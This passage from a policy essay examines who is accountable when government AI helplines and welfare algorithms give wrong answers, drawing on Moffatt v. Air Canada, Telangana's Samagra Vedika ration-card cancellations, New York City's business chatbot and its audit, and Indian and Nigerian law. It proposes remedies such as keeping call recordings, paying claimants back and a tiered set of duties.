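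India's government subsidises Sarvam, uses its technology and is due to own a small part of it, while the government's IT ministry writes AI policy. In Nigeria, the communications ministry launched GovGuide with NCAIR, the national AI centre. NCAIR belongs to NITDA, the IT regulator, which must approve public bodies' IT projects and reports to the ministry. The data protection commission is attached to the same ministry. *Nigeria inaugurates AI scaling hub, unveils $7.5m fund for public sector innovation* (Oluokun, 2026) reports that the ministry also promotes AI across public institutions, with money from the Gates Foundation. There is no evidence that any of these bodies has hidden an error, but nearly every office that might hear a Nigerian's complaint about GovGuide is under the same minister.

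### Who controls each layer

| Layer | Who usually controls it | Typical error | Who should repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and documents | The department that runs the scheme | Last year's income limit | That department |
| Speech recognition and synthesis | The speech supplier | A missing "not" | The supplier, after the operator reports it |
| Language model | The model company | A misreading of the right document | The operator, by adapting or replacing the model |
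| Prompt, search and filters | The operator | Rules from the wrong scheme | The operator |
| Servers and phone line | The cloud host and phone company | A call that drops before the exceptions | The host or phone company |
| Decision on the benefit | The department's officers | An officer who copies the assistant's answer | The department |

The department that runs the scheme should answer to the claimant for every row of the table, then recover the cost from whichever supplier was at fault. Business Standard's report *Data Security Council unveils AI liability guide for Indian enterprises* (2026) describes industry advice on dividing liability among the companies that use, develop and service AI. This advice may help a ministry write its contracts, but it doesn't give claimants any rights.

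GovGuide has no clear line of responsibility. Accounts differ on who built it. FMCIDE's launch statement names four partners but gives no way to report a wrong answer. Meta may have no duty to fix anything, since anyone can download its open models.

### A call about a widow's pension

Suppose a widow in Bihar who can't read rings a national assistant and asks in Bhojpuri whether she can get a pension. She says her son does not have a government job. The speech recogniser drops the "not". The assistant finds the correct rule, which in this invented scheme excludes families with a government employee, and tells her she is ineligible. Six months later, a neighbour in the same position starts receiving the pension. By then the widow has lost ₹6,600, at ₹1,100 a month.

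She never applied, so there is no file, refusal letter or decision to appeal against. Most complaint systems start from a decision, so they leave out people who gave up because of bad advice.

To put this right, the operator first needs a recording of the call, along with the transcript, the passages the assistant retrieved and the version of each component in use that day. The transcript alone would count against her, because it shows her saying that her son had a government job. Phone audio takes up about 8 kilobytes a second, so 8,000 three-minute calls a day for 90 days would fill roughly one terabyte, the size of an ordinary hard disk. But she took more than 90 days to discover the mistake, so the operator should keep recordings for longer, perhaps a year, when the assistant told the caller they didn't qualify, with a separate body holding those callers' identities.

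The widow also needs to be able to find the recording by its reference number or, if she has lost that, by her phone number and the rough date. She should be able to complain in spoken Bhojpuri on the number she rang before, and a relative or village health worker should be able to do it for her. If the operator can't produce the recording, the department should accept her account.

Many callers will never learn that their answer was wrong, so the operator has to look for them. If an assistant gets 8,000 calls a day, 2% of them about an income limit, and it gives the wrong limit for ten days, it will have misinformed 1,600 people. Calling them all back at five minutes each would take 133 hours, or about a week for four staff.

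### Whether the state must honour the answer

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The policy on another page of the airline's website didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused his. The company argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He ruled that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

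Moffatt had to prove five things: that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been careless, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. The widow might be able to prove the last four. The duty of care is harder, because Rivers based it on the commercial relationship between a company and its customer, and the widow paid nothing for her call. Moffatt also had a screenshot as evidence. The ruling was a small-claims decision, which doesn't bind other courts even in Canada.

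Courts are often reluctant to hold governments to mistaken advice. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled against a retired navy welder who had lost six months of a disability pension after government staff misinformed him about how much he could earn. The Court reasoned that only a law can authorise payments from public funds. Otherwise, a mistake by a clerk or a chatbot could change who qualifies for a benefit.

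That objection applies when an assistant promises too much. The widow's assistant promised too little, and the law already entitles her to the pension, so the department can pay her without breaking any rule. A ministry could settle most cases in advance:

- If the assistant wrongly told someone that she didn't qualify, her claim counts from the date of the call.
- If it wrongly told her that she did qualify, she doesn't get the benefit, but the state refunds the fares and fees she spent on applying and doesn't penalise her.
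- If it gave the wrong fee or deadline, the office honours the answer wherever officials already have the power to make exceptions.

This would not cost much. If 50 callers a month each won six months' back pay at ₹1,100 a month, the state would pay out ₹330,000 a month (less than US$4,000), which it already owed them.

### Telangana's ration cards

The widow also needs an official who can and will overrule the machine. Telangana's experience with Samagra Vedika shows how hard this can be. The system, which determines eligibility and is not a chatbot, combines records from up to 30 government databases and flags families that seem to break a rule, such as the one against owning a car.

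The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes the case of Bismillah Bee, whose husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw. The software matched him to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Officials had cancelled the family's ration card in 2016. They took four years to decide on the renewal application, then rejected it in 2021 because of the car. With help from ASEEM, a non-profit, Bee found the car's real owner. Officials admitted the mistake but turned her down again, saying her income was too high. The investigation found that this was also wrong.

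Officials had to give reasons and evidence to overrule Samagra Vedika, but not to agree with it. That requirement probably did as much harm as the faulty match, and a national assistant's complaints office could easily adopt the same rule.

S. Q. Masood, an activist who works with ASEEM, took the case to the Supreme Court of India. His lawyer argued that the state had used a computer algorithm to cancel ration cards without hearing the families, according to Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards*. In *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), the judges ordered field checks of all the roughly 1.9 million cards cancelled under a 2016 directive. They also ordered the state's most senior civil servant to explain in an affidavit what checks officials had made before cancelling the cards.

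By July 2022, Telangana had processed 205,734 of 491,899 applications for rechecking and approved 15,471, or 7.5%, from families the state should have been feeding. The state had earlier put the system's rate of mistaken matches below 5%. The algorithm's true error rate could be higher or lower than 7.5%. Only about a quarter of the affected families applied, and they may have had stronger cases than the rest. The officials who rechecked the cards may also have deferred to the algorithm again, and some cancellations had nothing to do with it.

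In November 2023 Telangana's High Court found two other petitioners eligible, but they still had to wait for food until the state issued new ration cards, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich*. The state then used Samagra Vedika to vet applications for those cards (South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*). In July 2026, ASEEM and the Internet Freedom Foundation were still asking the state to carry out the Supreme Court's directions. By then, the chief minister had ordered a new card with AI-based profiling, meant to eliminate the "human interface" in welfare (South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop 'illegal' unified card plan*, 2026).

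The officer reviewing the widow's complaint should listen to the recording, give reasons whichever way the decision goes, and have the power to start the pension that day. If the case is still undecided after a set period, perhaps 30 days, payments should begin provisionally. Some people would receive money they weren't entitled to, but the department could limit that by deciding cases on time.

### New York's business chatbot

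New York City launched a chatbot in 2023 to explain its rules to business owners. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it the next year and found that it gave unlawful advice. It told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips, for example, and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers. The city kept the chatbot online, according to *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024). Officials corrected some answers, seemed to narrow the range of questions it would take, and added a warning not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. A ministry that tells people to ring its assistant can't reasonably also tell them not to rely on it.

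The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) shows why a ministry shouldn't accept an operator's own figures. It examined the chatbot as part of a wider portal that had cost more than $100 million. The technology office claimed over 95% accuracy, but it had divided by a different count of prompts. The auditors divided by the number of questions people asked and got 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. Users asked more than 2,200 questions that July and August but gave only 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors therefore reported 71% dissatisfaction, which doesn't measure how often the chatbot was wrong. Nor does the office's figure of about 2%, which it reported as if everyone who gave no rating had been satisfied.

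The auditors also tested the assistant themselves. They asked the same question about business rubbish twice and got a refusal, then a detailed answer. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" failed but worked when reworded as "5 year old kid", which suggests that people with limited English would get worse service. The office's report for August recorded no inconsistent answers.

The office disagreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations, including more thorough testing of the chatbot, and the auditors couldn't force it to accept them. The chatbot closed five weeks later because a new mayor was looking for savings and a member of his transition team had read the reporters' work (The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026)). The chatbot had stayed online for nearly two years after the reporters exposed it, and closing it did not help anyone who had already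 followed its advice. By July the new administration had begun to use AI more widely, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

### What Indian law requires

India has plenty of guidance on AI and some older laws that can compel a ministry to act, but those laws weren't written to cover bad advice from an AI assistant.

The main guidance is the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a committee that the IT ministry appointed. It recommends "graded" liability, which would depend on what each party did, how risky the use was and whether the party had taken proper care. It also recommends that organisations publish transparency reports and give people ways to complain. The law firm JSA (2025) reports that these complaint channels should be available in several languages. These measures are voluntary. A national system for recording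 AI incidents is a medium-term aim.

The committee concluded that India didn't yet need a separate AI law because existing laws, including consumer protection law, could deal with many of the risks. But India's Consumer Protection Act excludes free services, so it probably wouldn't help the widow.

Four other routes are binding:

- **Information requests.** Under the Right to Information Act, officials normally have 30 days to reply. Telangana's IT department refused to release Samagra Vedika's source code because the supplier, Posidex, had "rights over" it. The Act protects trade secrets unless the public interest in releasing them is greater, so a refusal like this is open to appeal.
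- **State audit.** The Comptroller and Auditor General can examine how ministries spend money, and its reports go to parliament. It can't order a ministry to pay a claimant.
- **Welfare law.** The National Food Security Act requires a grievance officer in every district. Bee had that protection on paper throughout her seven years without a card.
- **The courts.** Judges can order a state to act, as they did in Telangana. In April 2025 the Supreme Court also declared a right to inclusive digital access, in a case about people whose disabilities kept them from passing online identity checks (The India Forum's *Rights in the Aadhaar Machine* (2025)). A caller whose dialect the assistant can't recognise might build on that ruling, but the argument would be new.

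The government has been moving towards a law. Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, reported in April that an official group would press for a single framework covering chatbot developers. In July the IT ministry's top official said it was probably time to consider separate legislation. The minister promised a consultation paper within a month of 8 October, but it was still delayed in early December, which the ministry attributed to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). The telecoms regulator has drafted a duty for phone companies to report serious AI incidents, according to Business Standard's *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos* (2026). A ministry running a helpline would not have to report under it.

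A new law might not cover the ministry either. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, points out that nearly all of India's AI rules so far target platforms and private companies. He argues for a law that holds the state to the same standard, and uses Bee's case to show why. Because one ministry issued most of the rules without a vote in parliament, it can easily withdraw them.

### What Nigerian law requires

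People in Nigeria have a more specific right on paper. Section 37 of the country's Data Protection Act protects them from decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects. Even where the Act allows such decisions, people can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

That would help a Nigerian in Bismillah Bee's position more than one in the widow's. Because GovGuide gives information, the ministry could argue that "you don't qualify" is advice and not a decision. A department could also avoid section 37 by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends. The data protection commission has already seen organisations neglect human review, especially in credit scoring. According to Glory Chidera Madueke's September 2026 analysis for African Arguments, the commission strongly suspects that many people have been refused benefits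 without learning the real reason.

Madueke asks who would hear an appeal when the government runs the system. Nigeria has no clear answer. Public IT projects must get clearance from NITDA, but this happens before launch and gives a caller no remedy. The communications minister has proposed a National AI Trust, and the national AI strategy calls for an independent regulator. *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* (Adaramola) describes various attempts to regulate AI, but a claimant can't rely on any of them until it becomes law.

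Nigeria's Freedom of Information Act may be more useful than any of these proposals. It gives public bodies seven days to reply to requests, and it also covers private companies that use public money or provide public services, so it may well cover Publica AI. India's information law covers a private body only if the government controls or substantially finances it, so Sarvam could argue that it isn't covered.

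| | Binding now | Advice, drafts and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| India | Right to Information Act; state audit; welfare law; court orders | 2025 guidelines; industry liability guide; telecoms draft; AI law |
| Nigeria | Section 37 of the Data Protection Act; Freedom of Information Act; NITDA clearance | National AI strategy; National AI Trust; AI legislation |

Brazil goes further than either in making the state pay. Article 37 of its constitution makes public bodies liable for harm that their agents cause, and the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. The same applies to private companies that provide public services. A Brazilian widow would still have to persuade a court that a chatbot's answer counts as an agent's act, but she wouldn't have to prove the hardest parts of Moffatt's case. Few countries in the Global South have AI laws that would help her more directly. Pattanaik cites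 the Global Index on Responsible AI, which found that most have only non-binding frameworks.

### Which mechanisms can force a correction

| Mechanism | Who can start it | Access it needs | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The ministry | Logs, versions, the supplier's staff | Repairs, refunds, an end to the contract |
| Independent audit | The state auditor, or a ministry that hires one | Contracts, call records, the live service | Usually just an official reply |
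| Published test results | The operator, or anyone able to test | Questions, answers, grading rules | Nothing |
| Incident reports | The operator, its staff or a caller | Call records | An investigation, if a law or contract requires one |
| Legislative review | Members of parliament | Ministers, papers, budgets | Testimony; changes to laws and spending |
| Journalism and research | Anyone | The live service, freedom to publish | Nothing directly |
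| Court action | The person harmed; in India, also a public-interest petitioner | Evidence and a lawyer | Payment, disclosure, a change of practice |

The mechanisms that are easiest to start have the least power to force a change. Reporters needed nobody's permission to test New York's chatbot, but they couldn't make the city fix it. India's Supreme Court could give Telangana orders, but only after a public-interest case that had begun in a lower court two years earlier. A ministry should therefore link the easier mechanisms to the stronger ones, for example by promising in advance that a published finding of serious error will trigger an independent audit, and that it will respond publicly to the audit within 60 days.

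Contract terms are the quickest to introduce because they don't need a new law. These seem the most useful:

- The ministry, the state auditor and the complaints office can all inspect logs, prompts and versions, and question the supplier's engineers.
- The supplier can't use its ownership of the software to block publication of test results or a reply to an information request.
- The supplier corrects a wrong benefit rule within a day and helps to find the callers who heard it.
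- The ministry pays only for work it has received. New York paid one contractor $2.5 million to plan the wider portal, and couldn't show the auditors a detailed plan or cost estimates.

Without the first two terms, buying from a private company can make a system harder to investigate than one the state built itself, as David Nolan argues in Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024). Sarvam says Maharashtra will be able to inspect the systems its officials use, according to Open Magazine. That is a good start if the state employs people who know what to look for. Madueke makes the same point about Nigeria, where officials will need to tell a real explanation from "a cleverly designed dashboard".

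A serious weakness of a contract is that only the ministry can enforce it. The ministry might not do so if it wants to avoid embarrassment, and the claimant can't sue over terms she never signed. The complaint route, the deadline and the rule on back pay should therefore also be in regulations that she can enforce in court.

Incident reporting works only if staff don't suffer for it. The contract should define an incident by its effect, such as a caller losing money or missing treatment, and require the operator to report it within a few days to somebody outside the ministry. Published totals should list each language separately, because a year with no reported incidents in Bhojpuri, for example, would more likely mean that nobody could complain in Bhojpuri than that the assistant made no mistakes.

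Parliaments control the assistant's funding but may have little time to oversee it. In its 2026 monsoon session, India's parliament passed 12 bills, 11 of them without debate, according to an Open Magazine headline. A parliament could require the ministry to submit a short yearly report on errors, complaints upheld and money repaid before it can renew the assistant's budget. Reviewing that report would take members less time than a full inquiry.

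Researchers need little more than permission to test the live service and publish what they find, and the operator's terms of use should give it. They don't need citizens' recordings. A separate test line would keep their questions out of the usage figures.

### Matching duties to the stakes

India's guidelines tell regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy regimes", and there is a good argument for that advice. Suppose a helpline would answer 8,000 questions a day and get 90% of them right. If new duties delay it by six months, citizens lose about 1.3 million correct answers. They also avoid about 146,000 wrong ones, but many people would ask a broker, a neighbour or a commercial chatbot instead and may do no better. Heavy duties also favour large companies that can afford compliance staff, and an operator that fears lawsuits may make its assistant refer every difficult question to an office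 40 kilometres away.

These costs are a reason to start with light duties for simple questions and add more as the possible harm grows.

| What the assistant does | Example | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Gives general facts | Office hours, a passport fee | A reference number, a spoken complaint route, quick corrections |
| Advises a person about her own case | Whether a widow qualifies for a pension | The same, plus longer-kept recordings, back pay and an offer to apply anyway |
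| Decides or acts | Stopping a ration card, filing a form | All of these, plus an outside audit before launch, and notice, reasons and human review before a benefit stops |

The first row needs little more than a disk and a few staff. If 1% of 8,000 daily callers complained and each complaint took half an hour, seven people could handle them. A ministry that can afford to run the helpline can probably afford those seven salaries.

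Offering to let people apply anyway may be the most valuable duty on the list. The assistant would tell the widow that she may not qualify, based on what it has heard, and ask whether she wants to apply, rather than tell her she is ineligible. If she says yes, she gets a file, a deadline and a decision she can appeal. The drawback is more hopeless applications. In New York, 46% of the childcare applications made through the city's portal were ineligible, and the auditors wanted the software to warn people earlier. The assistant can give that warning too, provided it leaves the choice to the caller.

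Someone other than the operator has to decide which row a service belongs in, and should base the decision on what callers ask. An operator has a strong incentive to call its assistant "information only", and that description would have fitted the widow's assistant.
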